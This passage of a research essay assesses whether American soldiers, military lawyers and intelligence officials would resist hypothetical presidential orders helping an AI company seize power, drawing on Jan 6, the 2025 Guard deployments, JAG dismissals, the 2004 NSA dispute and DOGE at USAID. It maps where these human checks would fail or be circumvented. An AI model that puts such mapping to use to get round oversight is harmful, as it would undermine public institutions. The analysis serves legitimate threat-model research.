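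On 3 January 2021 all ten living former defense secretaries, who had served presidents of both parties, published a letter. Eric Edelman, a former defense official, told Seyler (2021), in *Defense secretaries' letter warning Trump was signed by all*, that he had collected the signatures in two days. Carter, Cheney and colleagues wrote in *All 10 living former defense secretaries* that involving the military in election disputes would lead into "dangerous, unlawful and unconstitutional territory". They addressed Miller by name and warned that officials who carried out such measures might face criminal penalties. The warning was credible because a new president, with a new attorney general, was due to take office in 17 days. Officials who expected an AI company's power to be permanent would have much less reason to fear one.

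### The Capitol

By January 2021, the fear of misusing troops was affecting how the Pentagon used them even for ordinary purposes. When the mayor of Washington asked for Guard soldiers to direct traffic and manage crowds on 6 January, the day Congress would certify the result, McCarthy at first resisted. The Pentagon then approved the request but kept the soldiers west of Ninth Street, away from the Capitol, and barred them from carrying batons or wearing helmets and body armor without Miller's personal authorization. Miller later wrote that troops on Capitol Hill would have reinforced a "crazy narrative" that the military meant to overturn the election.

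Then Trump's supporters broke into the Capitol and stopped the count. Trump gave the Guard no order that day. Miller ordered it in at 3:04 p.m., and it reached the Capitol by 5:40. The House committee concluded that nobody had delayed it on purpose (*Guard Deployment Wasn't Intentionally Delayed on Jan. 6, House Committee Finds*, 2022). The committee also accepted that some officials had "genuine concerns" that Trump might give an illegal order to use the military (quoted in Salon, 2022).

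Part of order 5 therefore happened without soldiers. A crowd kept Congress from meeting for several hours, and the armed forces, determined to stay out of politics, were slow to arrive. A president who wanted the same result for an AI company might not need officers willing to surround the Capitol. He could use a crowd or the company's own guards, and rely on the army's reluctance to appear there. Miller and McCarthy's safeguards were sensible precautions against a president who wanted troops near Congress, but they worked badly when Congress needed protection.

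On 12 January all eight members of the Joint Chiefs of Staff signed the *Message to the Joint Force* (2021). They called the riot "a direct assault on the U.S. Congress", told troops that disrupting the constitutional process was against the law, and said that Biden would be inaugurated on 20 January. They could be so definite because the states, the courts and Congress had already settled who had won, so the generals did not have to judge that themselves. Troops would have no comparable ruling when they received orders 3 or 4. By order 5 a court would have ruled, but the president would be defying it.

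### Restraint, luck or insubordination

Nobody in this episode refused an order. Officials advised against using troops, delayed their use, offered the Guard instead and disagreed in public. Milley commanded no troops, so he could not have refused an order to deploy them. Esper could have faced such an order, but Trump never invoked the Insurrection Act. The soldiers waiting outside Washington, whose obedience would have mattered most, never had to decide whether to obey. Trump's own hesitation explains part of the outcome. He could have signed the proclamation on 1 June over everyone's objections, and the law would have been largely on his side.

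One interpretation is that professional norms held. Glasser and Baker conclude that the plot to keep Trump in power failed partly because he did not understand that Milley and others "had never been Trump's generals". The best evidence for this interpretation comes from the period after Trump replaced Esper with Miller. A Pentagon official described Miller as willing to do the White House's bidding, yet Miller testified that his first priority was to return the department to being a "nonpoliticized entity". Secretary of State Mike Pompeo, publicly one of the most loyal cabinet members, arranged daily calls with Milley and Meadows to see the transfer of power through. If resistance had depended only on Esper and Milley, Miller's appointment should have weakened it more than it did. However, nobody gave Miller an unlawful order either.

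Milley was less confident. He called it "a very close-run thing" and wondered what more capable people could have done. Chance certainly helped. Trump told Glasser and Baker that he had picked Milley only because Mattis opposed the choice, and two other likely candidates from the army had declined to be considered. The outcome also depended on Trump having only two weeks left in office in January 2021. He appears to have drawn a lesson from the episode. When reporters from The New York Times (2026) reminded him in January 2026 that he had not used the National Guard to seize ballot boxes in 2020, he replied, "Well, I should have," though he doubted that the Guard was "sophisticated enough" to detect the cheating he alleged.

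Others think it was the generals who broke the rules. RedState's *President Trump's Alleged War With His Generals* (2022) describes a self-indulgent clique of officers who no longer do what they dislike. Hodges makes a more careful case in *A Duty to Disobey?* (2022), published on the national security law site Lawfare. He thinks an order to shoot protesters in the legs would almost certainly have been manifestly unlawful, but an order merely to deploy troops at home probably would not have been. Milley could have advised against deploying troops and written strict rules for the use of force, but it is unclear whether he had any legal basis to disobey. Hodges argues that Milley instead worked behind the president's back to prevent orders that had not been given. This concealment also removed the usual check on a defiant general, because the president could not punish defiance he did not know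 about.

Hodges accepts that Milley's motives seem honorable. He borrows the philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that an emergency may force someone to do wrong, and that others should still condemn the act so that it does not become normal. Hodges thinks removing a dangerous president is a job for Congress, or for the vice president and cabinet, and that a general who cannot carry out lawful orders should resign. This argument is strong against Milley's resistance to the Afghan withdrawal, where the voters' choice was clear and a later president could have reversed it. It is weaker when the president is trying to stop voters from choosing again. Impeachment takes weeks at best, and a raid on a rival company could be over in a night. If Milley had resigned in June 2020, a successor chosen by Trump would have been the president's chief military adviser when the draft orders on voting machines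 circulated in December.

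## Troop deployments and dismissals in the United States, 2025–26

In his second term Trump gave the kind of order that Esper and Milley had resisted in June 2020. Between June and October 2025 he sent troops to American cities or arranged for governors to send them, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who supported the policy, passed the orders down. The soldiers mostly went where their commanders sent them. States and cities sued, and judges imposed most of the limits on the deployments.

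### Los Angeles

Protests against immigration raids broke out in Los Angeles on 6 June 2025. The next day Trump brought part of the California National Guard into federal service despite Governor Gavin Newsom's objection. According to Fortune (2025), no president had deployed a state's Guard without the governor's permission since 1965, when Lyndon Johnson used soldiers to protect civil rights marchers in Alabama.

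Trump called up the Guard under section 12406 of the federal law on the armed forces, not the Insurrection Act. Section 12406 lets a president do this if there is a foreign invasion, a rebellion or the danger of one, or if the president cannot enforce federal law with the "regular forces". Courthouse News reported a force of up to 4,000 Guard soldiers and 700 Marines.

The troops' official task was to protect federal staff and buildings. They could hold someone briefly until police arrived, but they could not make arrests. On 13 June, Marines outside a federal building detained an Army veteran who had crossed a taped line on his way to a government office. Other soldiers went with immigration agents on raids. Much of this work resembles order 3, in which troops guard an AI company's data centres. It was protective, had an official reason, and met little open resistance in the ranks.

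In September 2025, after a trial, Judge Charles Breyer ruled that the administration had broken the Posse Comitatus Act by using troops as police. The troops' training materials listed kinds of police work that the Act forbids, but their superiors had told them that a "constitutional exception" allowed four of these, including crowd control and security patrols. The troops acted on that assurance. Breyer found that no such exception existed.

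The trial also revealed an objection by Major General Scott Sherman, who commanded the troops. He testified that he had opposed an early plan to support immigration agents in MacArthur Park because the date was Father's Day and the park would be crowded. He said that a Border Patrol chief, Gregory Bovino, had then questioned his loyalty to the country. Sherman's objection was practical, and it only delayed the operation, which went ahead on a weekday in July. An officer who advised against guarding a data centre on the day of a large protest might also only delay the deployment.

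The government's factual case for the deployment was also weak. James McPherson, a former top lawyer of the Navy, said the administration had found its facts on podcasts and on Truth Social, Trump's social network (Defense One (2025)). Soldiers standing in quiet streets could see some of that weakness for themselves. Yet in the Ninth Circuit's *Newsom v. Trump* (2025), three appeals judges had already let the deployment continue because they thought they owed the president great deference. A private who refused to go in June would have been setting his own view of the facts against that of a president the appeals court had just sided with.

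### Washington, Memphis, Portland and Chicago

The legal basis varied from city to city.

| City | Troops | Claimed authority | Outcome in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, June 2025 | Up to 4,000 California Guard and 700 Marines | Section 12406 | Appeals judges first allowed it, then ruled against it |
| Washington, August 2025 | The city's own Guard and units from several states, more than 2,000 in all | President's direct command of the capital's Guard, and consent of the other states' governors | A judge ruled against it, but an appeals court let it continue |
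| Memphis, October 2025 | Tennessee Guard | Governor's own command, at Trump's request | A judge ruled against it, but the ruling did not take effect during the state's appeal, and the Guard stayed |
| Portland, September 2025 | 200 Oregon Guard, then troops from California and Texas | Section 12406 | A judge blocked it |
| Chicago, October 2025 | 300 Illinois Guard, then troops from Texas | Section 12406 | A judge blocked it, and the Supreme Court left her order in place |

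In Washington, soldiers patrolled railway stations and tourist sites, and some picked up litter. They were unarmed at first but later carried weapons. Because a president can deploy the capital's Guard without a governor's agreement, Washington is the easiest American city to put troops in. Congress and the Supreme Court are also there, so a president preparing for order 5 might already have soldiers near both, on a mission that the courts had allowed to continue.

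Portland is the best test of whether the administration would obey a judge. On 4 October Judge Karin Immergut, a Trump appointee, blocked the use of Oregon's Guard in the city. The next day the administration sent California soldiers who were already in federal service, and called up Texas soldiers for Oregon. Immergut then issued a second order covering the Guard of every state, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon's *Opinion and Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2025) recounts. Her first order had covered only Oregon's soldiers, so the administration had not openly defied her. But her reasons applied equally to California's soldiers, some of whom had reached Oregon before she ruled again.

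A president could use the same tactic in order 5, reading a ruling against the company as narrowly as its wording allowed and continuing by another route. The California soldiers were not defying a court as far as they could tell, because their commanders could point out that the court's order did not mention them.

Judge April Perry blocked the deployment in Chicago on 9 October, five days after Trump called up the Illinois Guard. The appeals court let the soldiers remain under federal command but barred them from deploying. The rulings restrained the soldiers without any of them having to object. The administration took the case to the Supreme Court.

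### The Supreme Court's order and what followed

On 23 December 2025, in *Trump v. Illinois*, the Supreme Court refused to lift Perry's order. The majority concluded that "regular forces" in section 12406 probably means the regular military, not civilian agents. On that reading, a president may call up the Guard on this ground only if he could not enforce the law even with the regular military. That condition makes sense only where the military may legally enforce the law, which the Posse Comitatus Act normally forbids. Trump had not invoked a statutory exception.

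The president relied on his inherent power to protect federal staff and property. But the executive branch had argued for decades that such protection is not law enforcement, so troops could provide it without breaking the Posse Comitatus Act. The majority ruled against the government, reasoning that if protection is not law enforcement, it is hard to see how a president could call up the Guard to provide it under a statute about enforcing the laws.

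Three justices dissented. Samuel Alito, joined by Clarence Thomas, complained that the Court had decided the case on a point that Illinois had given up in the lower courts. Howe's *Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to deploy National Guard in Illinois* traces the point, a close reading of two words, to a brief by Marty Lederman, a law professor who was not a party to the case. The most important limit on the president's use of troops in 2025 therefore depended partly on his brief.

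Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result on narrower grounds. He noted that the decision did not affect the Insurrection Act or the president's claimed power to protect federal property with regular troops, and that presidents might now use regular soldiers more often. For order 3, these powers would let a president send regular soldiers to the data centres immediately, without involving a governor.

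The administration complied, and on 31 December Trump announced that he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland, though he said it might return in a stronger form. Techdirt's *Appeals Court Tells Trump California National Guard Members Are No Longer His* describes the very short ruling that ended federal control of California's Guard. By then the Los Angeles deployment had lasted about half a year. JURIST's *Federal judge orders Trump to end California National Guard federalization* reports that it had already shrunk to about 300 soldiers, but the government had extended its control until at least February 2026 (California Governor's Office (2025)).

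The Ninth Circuit ruled more fully on 23 October 2026, more than 16 months after the first soldiers arrived, when a divided panel found that Trump had probably acted illegally (Law360's *9th Circ. Blocks Trump's Calif. National Guard Deployment*). The judges rejected his claim of a rebellion as falling outside a "range of honest judgment", according to a release from the governor's office in Newsroom America's *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal* (2026). Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, notes that the ruling had little immediate effect because the troops had left months earlier. He thinks it matters for future cases because the judges gave the president only limited deference and defined "rebellion" narrowly.

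This ruling weakens the forecast that judges will accept almost any presidential account of an emergency. It concerned a statute other than the Insurrection Act, but a president who described protesters outside a data centre as rebels would now find it harder to convince judges in the western states.

The speed of the courts matters more if a company needs only days to seize power. Perry took five days to stop the Chicago deployment. In Los Angeles, Breyer ruled against the administration within a week of the call-up, but appeals judges suspended his order the same day. Judges could act quickly in both cases partly because everyone could see the troops. Order 4 might be carried out before a court could hold a hearing, and nobody could sue over order 1 without knowing about it.

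### Minnesota

On 15 January 2026, three weeks after the Supreme Court ruled against his use of section 12406, Trump threatened to invoke the Insurrection Act unless Minnesota's politicians stopped people he called insurrectionists. Thousands of federal immigration agents were working in and around Minneapolis, and protests had grown after one of them shot and killed Renee Good, an American citizen, on 7 January. On 16 January Trump said he saw no reason to use the Act for the time being. The Pentagon still told about 1,500 soldiers stationed in Alaska to prepare to deploy.

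The forces never received an order to go. As in June 2020, they had prepared to obey while the president was still deciding. A soldier who wanted to refuse would have had a weaker legal position than in Los Angeles, because Trump would have been using the statute that Congress wrote for this purpose. Nothing suggests that officers forced him to step back, so this episode is evidence more about a president's choice than about the military's.

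Trump does not appear to have invoked the Act since. In its release about the October ruling, California's government still treated false claims of rebellion as a danger to the November midterm elections.

In March 2026 Senator Jack Reed asked General Gregory Guillot, who leads the command responsible for military operations in North America, about the law against troops at polling places. Guillot replied that he knew the law and "would not follow an unlawful order". This was a clear public commitment from the commander who would probably receive such an order, but it concerned one of the easiest illegal orders to recognize. He was not asked what he would do if government lawyers approved an order to seize a technology company's computers.

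### Who gives the advice

Trump and Hegseth also removed some of the people who would hear such orders first. On 21 February 2025 they dismissed General Charles Q. Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, along with the head of the Navy and the second-ranking Air Force general. Hegseth also dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, Lieutenant Generals Joe Berger and Charles Plummer.

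Hegseth had fired or sidelined more than a dozen senior officers by July 2026, according to The BL:UF's *Five Former Defense Secretaries — Including Trump's Own — Call the Pentagon Firings "Reckless"* (2026). They included General Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, who lost his post in April 2026 during the war with Iran. Most received no explanation, according to a Fox News report cited in AlterNet's *'Fear' among senior military leaders over purge of top defense officials*.

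The administration's legal case for the removals is strong. The president is commander in chief, officers hold their posts at his pleasure, and the Senate votes on their most senior replacements. Barack Obama replaced two commanders of the war in Afghanistan in little more than a year. Even a critical article in Just Security accepts that the first removals were the president's constitutional prerogative. It objects that they broke a norm, because the chairman's four-year term begins in an odd-numbered year and is supposed to carry him across a change of president, and nobody had accused these officers of misconduct or insubordination.

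Lawfare reports that Hegseth said on Fox News he wanted lawyers who gave "sound constitutional advice" and did not act as "roadblocks". A defense secretary may reasonably want lawyers who look for legal ways to carry out a policy. Ham defends the dismissals in *The JAG Corps Is Broken* and thinks the press reaction was predictable.

According to a CNN report summarized by Dawn, however, before Hegseth dismissed him, Berger had raised constitutional concerns about using the Guard for immigration enforcement and questioned whether mass dismissals of civil servants were legal. The timing does not prove the motive, but a defense official who knew Hegseth's thinking told CNN that removing the two men was an easy way to "put the entire JAG corps on notice" (KTVZ). Four serving judge advocates were among those who described the firings to CNN as warning shots.

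Hegseth's choice of replacements is on weaker legal ground than the removals. Maurer, in Just Security's *Can We Do This?*, writes that Hegseth chose less experienced lawyers from the National Guard, contrary to historical practice and the statutes that govern these appointments. Protect Democracy, a group that campaigns against what it sees as abuses of executive power, reports in *Safeguarding the role of America's military lawyers* (2026) that the Pentagon has also sent judge advocates to prosecute civilians and serve as immigration judges. These assignments leave commanders with fewer lawyers to consult.

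These changes matter most for order 4. A colonel who doubted the story about foreign agents would probably ask a judge advocate, whose own superior owes his post to Hegseth. The lawyer may still give honest advice, and federal law forbids anyone in the department from interfering with it. General Dan Caine, whom Trump chose to succeed Brown, promised the Senate that he would protect the lawyers' independence. But a lawyer who expects a warning to end his career has a reason to soften it. Baumgartner, Chamberlin and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Military Leaders Fear Speaking Up, Everyone Is at Risk* that the remedy is to let leaders raise legal concerns and challenge questionable orders without fear of retaliation.

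Caine has also described the officer's job narrowly, telling graduates of the National Defense University in June 2026 that officers should answer "can we do this?" and leave "should we do this?" to civilians. Maurer thinks legality belongs to the first question, so raising it is part of an officer's ordinary work, and that officers may give some advice on the second. A general who received order 1 would have nothing to add under Caine's division, because an agency plainly can stop writing reports, but under Maurer's he might at least warn that the change would leave Congress uninformed.

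An officer who objects may also end up leaving. Maurer cites reports that the commander responsible for Latin America retired early after his objections to the boat strikes went unheeded. The strikes continued after he left. Caine's legal counsel had reportedly advised that a commander who judged an order unlawful should ask to retire. If both accounts are accurate, the highest uniformed legal office was recommending a response that would keep a conscientious officer out of trouble but leave the order to his successor. For order 4, a general who followed this advice would delay the raid by about as long as it took the president to appoint a replacement.

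### A video about illegal orders

On 18 November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress, who had all served in the military or in intelligence agencies, released a video reminding current military and intelligence personnel that they could refuse illegal orders. This is an accurate, if brief, statement of the law. Two days later Trump accused the lawmakers on Truth Social of seditious behavior and wrote that it was punishable by death.

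The administration pursued Senator Mark Kelly because he is a retired Navy captain, and retired career officers remain subject to military law. In January 2026 Hegseth formally censured him, and Kelly sued (ABA Journal). Hegseth had also begun a process that could lower Kelly's retired rank and pension. In February federal prosecutors asked a grand jury in Washington to indict lawmakers over the video, and the grand jury refused. Two days later Judge Richard Leon blocked the Pentagon from punishing Kelly, ruling that it had probably violated his freedom of speech. The administration appealed.

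The lawmakers fared well legally at first, but the case against Kelly showed retired officers that their rank and pension might be at risk. In June 2020 they could criticize Trump freely because he could not dismiss them. Now a retired general without a senator's platform and lawyers might prefer to say nothing. In *General Officers and Speaking Truth to Power, In Search of Courage* (NSL4A, 2026), the former ambassador John Feeley complains that only a small group of the more than 7,000 retired senior officers have spoken out about Trump and Hegseth. He blames cowardice, but many of them may think that retired officers should stay out of politics, as Huntington would have wished.

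In the video, the lawmakers also tried what the surveys suggest might work, a reminder of the law and a message from Congress. But the message that worked in the experiment came from both parties, while all six lawmakers in the video belonged to one, so Trump could present the reminder as a partisan attack. If a president sided with an AI company, the few members of Congress who objected early would probably come from the opposition and face the same problem.

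### Objections that outsiders cannot see

Few refusals of the domestic deployments became public. In the autumn of 2025, two members of the Illinois Guard, a captain and a staff sergeant, told reporters that they would refuse to deploy against people in their own state. Both were running for office, so refusing had political benefits for them that it would not have for most soldiers. The Orders Project, which gives service members outside legal advice, reported a rise in calls around the same time. Soldiers who call a lawyer have doubts, but they may still deploy.

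The shortage of public refusals is weak evidence that soldiers approved. Military rules limit what serving members may say, and Rosenblatt (2025) argues in *The Military's Social Media Purge* that the newest standards for online speech are deliberately vague, so that nobody can tell what they cover. Soldiers who object can also call in sick, ask for another assignment, or leave when their contract ends, without refusing publicly. Sherman's objection became known only because California sued and put him on the witness stand. Other commanders may have objected in private and had more effect than he did.

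Soldiers' disapproval may also show up later. In *A Year Later*, Angeloni and Tremitiere (2026) warn that using troops as police leads to escalation and disillusionment. Tremitiere works for Protect Democracy, which opposes such deployments, but the claim is plausible, since Guard soldiers leave jobs and families for these missions. If disillusioned soldiers quit, those who remain will on average be more willing to go next time.

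The orders were also easier to obey than the later test orders would be. Each had a statute or a claimed constitutional power behind it, and in Los Angeles an appeals court endorsed the president's position within two weeks. No governor sent state police to confront the soldiers, so nobody had to choose between a commander's order and a judge's warrant. Given the obedience of 2025, soldiers would very likely comply with the opening stage of order 3. That obedience is much weaker evidence of what they would do once a warrant arrived, and almost no evidence of how they would respond to order 5.

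*Who Checks the President?* (Rasmussen and Kwan 2026) argues that elected officials, constitutional institutions and the public, not the military, should check contentious policies. Events in 2025 largely followed this pattern, with soldiers deploying and judges deciding whether they could stay. But it worked only because the administration withdrew the troops after it lost in court. If Trump had kept them in Chicago, the judges would have depended on the US Marshals, who answer to the attorney general, to enforce their rulings.

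## Intelligence officers and civilian security officials

The marshals who would have had to enforce those rulings are civilians, like FBI agents and most intelligence analysts. Orders 1 and 2, which stop reports on the AI company and let its staff see classified files, would also go mostly to civilians. Civilians risk less than soldiers do by refusing an order, but a president can remove them more easily, and secrecy rules may keep outsiders from learning that they objected.

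### What a civilian risks

Refusing an order is not a crime for a civilian federal employee. Federal Times' *Do you have to obey now, grieve later* (2019) explains that employment law treats it as insubordination, meaning a willful refusal of an order that a superior was entitled to give. The usual penalty is dismissal. Soldiers posted to an intelligence agency remain under military law.

Since 2017 the Follow the Rules Act has forbidden agencies to fire, demote or punish employees for refusing an order that would break the law. Gotbaum and O'Keefe (2026), in *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders?*, say that few federal workers have heard of it and that the administration has weakened the bodies that hear their appeals. The Act does not cover the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and several other agencies, because the U.S. Code's definition of "agency"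 for this set of employment rules excludes them. It therefore protects a security officer at an aid agency who refuses an illegal order, but not an NSA analyst who does the same. Another statute, *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*, protects intelligence staff who report wrongdoing through approved channels, which is different from refusing to take part in it.

Intelligence staff also need a security clearance, and an agency can end a career by withdrawing it, without a formal dismissal. Their lawyers can lose clearances too. Mark Zaid is known for representing whistleblowers, including the intelligence officer whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. In February 2025 he sued on behalf of FBI employees who had investigated the 6 January attack, and the next month the director of national intelligence announced that she had revoked his clearance (U.S. District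 Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). The court blocked the revocation in December, after he had been without access to classified information for nine months.

### Where a complaint goes

An analyst who thought order 1 was protecting the company could complain to the agency's inspector general. The complaint must raise an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse in running an intelligence activity or the willful withholding of a material fact from Congress, and disagreements about policy do not count (DeVine 2022, *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*). The White House would say that the president sets intelligence priorities and that order 1 is policy, so the analyst's best argument would be that material facts were being willfully withheld from Congress.

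The inspector general has 14 days to judge whether an analyst's complaint is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects or distorts the complaint, the analyst may go to the committees directly. But the analyst must first notify the agency head, who in this case is enforcing the order, and follow that person's instructions on protecting classified material. An agency head with a conflict of interest is supposed to step aside, but the complaint then goes through the director of national intelligence or the defense secretary, who both serve the president. No court can review how the agency handles the complaint. The law does not protect an analyst who gives classified material to a journalist.

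The procedure worked, with difficulty, against a president in 2019. An intelligence officer complained about Trump's telephone call with Ukraine's president, and the inspector general for the intelligence agencies considered the matter urgent. The Office of Legal Counsel disagreed, arguing that the call was not an intelligence activity under the director of national intelligence. Congress obtained the complaint anyway, and the House impeached Trump. A complaint about Order 1 would be harder to exclude on that ground, because the order concerns an agency's own intelligence work.

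Congress has since given inspectors general sole authority to decide which complaints are urgent. This helps a whistleblower only if the inspector general is independent. Trump dismissed the inspector general who had handled the Ukraine complaint in April 2020. In January 2025 he dismissed about 17 more, including the Defense Department's inspector general, whose office is formally responsible for complaints from the NSA and three other intelligence agencies. A judge later ruled that these dismissals were illegal but reinstated no one.

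### Three officials in one evening, 1973

On 20 October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the break-in at the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate complex. Cox was demanding recordings of Nixon's conversations. Richardson refused and resigned, and so did his deputy, William Ruckelshaus (Andrews 2013, *What Was the Saturday Night Massacre?*). The third in line, Solicitor General Robert Bork, carried out the order. Bork meant to resign afterwards, but Richardson and Ruckelshaus persuaded him to stay for the good of the department.

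Nixon thus needed three attempts, much as the replacement model would suggest. Trump needed only two in January 2017, when he fired the acting attorney general, Sally Yates, for refusing to defend his ban on travelers from several mostly Muslim countries. That same night, her replacement told the department to defend the ban. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *After Yates firing, Nixon's Saturday Night Massacre is recalled* immediately compared the two episodes.

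The refusals of 1973 had more effect afterwards than at the time. The impeachment process began ten days later, a new special prosecutor took over on 1 November, and a judge ruled Cox's dismissal illegal. All this happened because the public knew who had resigned and why. A director who resigned over order 1 could not say why without revealing a secret, and voters might assume he had left for personal reasons.

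### The surveillance program, 2004

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the NSA to intercept some communications without the warrants that a 1978 law required. Michael Hayden, the agency's director, gathered 80 to 90 employees and told them they would do exactly what Bush had authorized and "not one photon or electron more". The attorney general had signed the authorization, the agency's lawyers supported it, and the employees carried it out.

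The White House decided who could know about the program, and until 2003 John Yoo was the only lawyer in the Office of Legal Counsel who knew about it. The attorney general asked the White House to give his deputy and his chief of staff access, but it did not agree. When the law professor Jack Goldsmith took over the office in October 2003, he and his colleague Patrick Philbin found that Yoo's memos misdescribed some of what the NSA was doing. So for two years employees had relied on legal advice that almost nobody could check. Order 1 could also reach analysts with a legal opinion that no one is cleared to question.

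The program needed renewing by 11 March 2004. Attorney General John Ashcroft was in intensive care, and his deputy, James Comey, refused to approve it, according to Comey's later testimony, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Panel told of a sickbed face-off*. Two of Bush's senior aides went to the hospital to get Ashcroft's signature. Comey got there first, and Ashcroft told the aides that Comey was in charge. The next morning Bush renewed the program with his White House counsel's signature. Comey, Goldsmith and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, drafted resignation letters, and other officials were ready to follow.

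Comey and Mueller each saw Bush alone on 12 March, and five days later he agreed to change the program. According to a timeline by the EFF, a digital rights group, Bush withdrew the NSA's authority to collect internet metadata (records of who contacted whom) in bulk and gave the agency a week to stop. A secret court later authorized the collection. History News Network's *George W. Bush Made Retroactive N.S.A. ‘Fix’ After Hospital Room Showdown* reports that Bush had also tried to authorize parts of the program retroactively, which did not satisfy the Justice Department.

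This is the strongest evidence that a threat to resign can work, but the officials kept cooperating while they made it. On 12 March Comey decided not to pull the FBI out, because Goldsmith had advised that the president's view of the law bound the whole executive branch. The threat may also have worked partly by informing Bush. Comey thought that Bush had not been fully told about the department's objections, although White House staff had known of them for weeks. A president who had made a deal with an AI company would already know what the order was for, so a threat to resign could not work by informing him of it.

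Congress did little to help. On 10 March the White House briefed eight congressional leaders about the dispute. The White House counsel said they had agreed that the program should continue, but three of the Democrats present later denied agreeing. The public learned of the program only in December 2005, from The New York Times.

### The Justice Department, January 2021

While Trump's allies were drafting orders to seize voting machines, Justice Department official Jeffrey Clark wanted to send Georgia officials a letter saying the department had found significant concerns about the election. ABA Journal's *Justice Department lawyers threatened mass resignations if Trump appointed loyalist* describes that claim as unsupported. Clark's superiors refused to send the letter, and Trump considered putting Clark in charge of the department.

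On 3 January the acting attorney general, Jeffrey Rosen, and his deputy, Richard Donoghue, met Trump in the Oval Office for three hours. According to Michigan Public (2021), Trump began by saying that Rosen was not "going to do anything to overturn the election". The officials told him that the department's leaders would resign together if he replaced Rosen with Clark. Cipollone, the White House counsel, called the plan a "murder-suicide pact". Trump left Rosen in his post.

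The parties disagree about how close this came to disaster. The Democratic chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee said the country had been "a half-step away from a full-blown constitutional crisis". *In Their Own Words* (2021), by the committee's Republican staff, argues that Trump did not use the department to overturn the election and that witnesses found his concerns reasonable. If he was only taking advice, the threat of mass resignation explains less of the outcome. But *Senate report details Trump's effort to overturn the 2020 presidential election* (2021), an Associated Press account published by PBS, says that a near-revolt in the department subsided only after that threat.

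Trump wanted the Justice Department's credibility, and the threatened resignations would have destroyed it, since Georgia's legislators would have had little reason to trust a letter from a department whose leaders had just resigned. An AI company would want things from the state that are useful whether or not anyone respects the official who provides them, such as silence about its activities or a password to a classified network.

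### Musk's team at the aid agency, 2025

The closest real case to order 2 was at the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran much of America's foreign aid. On 20 January 2025 Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to cut the federal bureaucracy, and he later said he had put Elon Musk in charge of it. Musk owned xAI, which builds the Grok chatbot, and had spent millions of dollars on Trump's campaign. Trump's order gave DOGE access to all *unclassified* agency records.

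DOGE staff arrived at USAID a week later. The agency gave them accounts, and within days they had the highest level of access to its computer systems and could read, send and delete email from every employee's account, according to the court opinion in *J. Does 1-26 v. Elon Musk* (FindLaw). On 30 January Nick Gottlieb, who directed employee relations, refused to dismiss a group of staff without due process. He told colleagues about the refusal in an email, quoted in Bloomberg's *Behind DOGE's Standoff at USAID* (2025), after learning that the agency was putting him on leave.

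On Saturday 1 February at least four young DOGE aides went from office to office searching desks, and asked to enter a secure room that requires a top-secret clearance. When a security official refused, one aide called Musk, who threatened to involve the US Marshals. The aides got at least some of what they wanted, and the agency put its security director, John Voorhees, and his deputy, Brian McGill, on leave. The agency also suspended staff in its inspector general's office that day, which disrupted the most obvious place for the two men to complain. By Bloomberg's account, the records the aides had been seeking all week were not classified, but included employees' personal details and logs of when they had used their badges and computers. With similar records, an AI company's staff could find out which officials had been reading about the company.

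Whether the officers were right to refuse depends on the aides' clearances. Knickmeyer and Lee's *USAID security chiefs put on leave after trying to stop Musk's team* (2025) originally reported that the law obliged the two men to refuse. A later version, in the Sentinel Colorado, says only that they "believed themselves" obliged. The judge in the USAID lawsuit wrote that the aides lacked the necessary clearances, but Katie Miller, a DOGE official, said that nobody had seen classified material without clearance.

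Trump had also made clearances easier to get. *Memorandum To Resolve the Backlog of Security Clearances* (Federal Register, 2025), signed on his first day, covered staff of the Executive Office of the President, which housed DOGE. Orpett (2025), in *Presidential Action on Security Clearance for White House Employees*, explains that people on a list from the White House counsel would immediately receive top-secret access for up to six months without a full investigation. If the aides were on that list, the officers were wrong about the law, though they were still entitled to ask for proof. ASIS International, an association of security managers, reported that it was unclear whether DOGE's staff had any clearances. In order 2 the president waives the checks himself, so an officer in Voorhees's position would lose even this ground for refusing.

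The government denied that a private businessman was commanding officials. Justice Department lawyers, quoted in the ABA Journal, said that Musk could only advise the president and pass on his directives. Peter Marocco, who was helping to run USAID, swore that DOGE could not legally direct him. The agency's acting head had explained an earlier round of suspensions by saying that staff seemed to be circumventing the president's orders "and the mandate from the American people". This argument applies the principle of civilian control to civil servants, and it has some merit, because Trump had won an election after promising to cut the bureaucracy and career officials cannot have a veto over that.

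Judge Theodore Chuang ruled on 18 March 2025 that the shutdown of USAID had probably violated the Constitution. Ten days later an appeals court suspended his order. In the court's view, the evidence so far showed Musk acting as an adviser, and unconventional conduct was not necessarily unconstitutional (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The case was still going in early 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Does 1-26 v. Musk*. In March 2026, long after the agency had closed, an appeals court blocked the plaintiffs from questioning Musk under oath (Tillman, 2026, *Elon Musk Deposition Blocked by Appeals Court in DOGE Fight*).

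The USAID case differs from order 2 in two ways. Musk was a temporary government employee, and neither the court nor the reporters describe his team as working for xAI. Trump also wanted to close USAID, so losing its security chiefs did not hinder him, whereas a president would need an intelligence agency to keep running. But the refusal held for less than a day, and it came when the team already controlled the computers. One USAID cybersecurity employee told the court that aides without clearances had used their administrator rights to let themselves into restricted areas. An intelligence officer who refused to admit company staff might likewise find that a colleague had already given them access to the computers.

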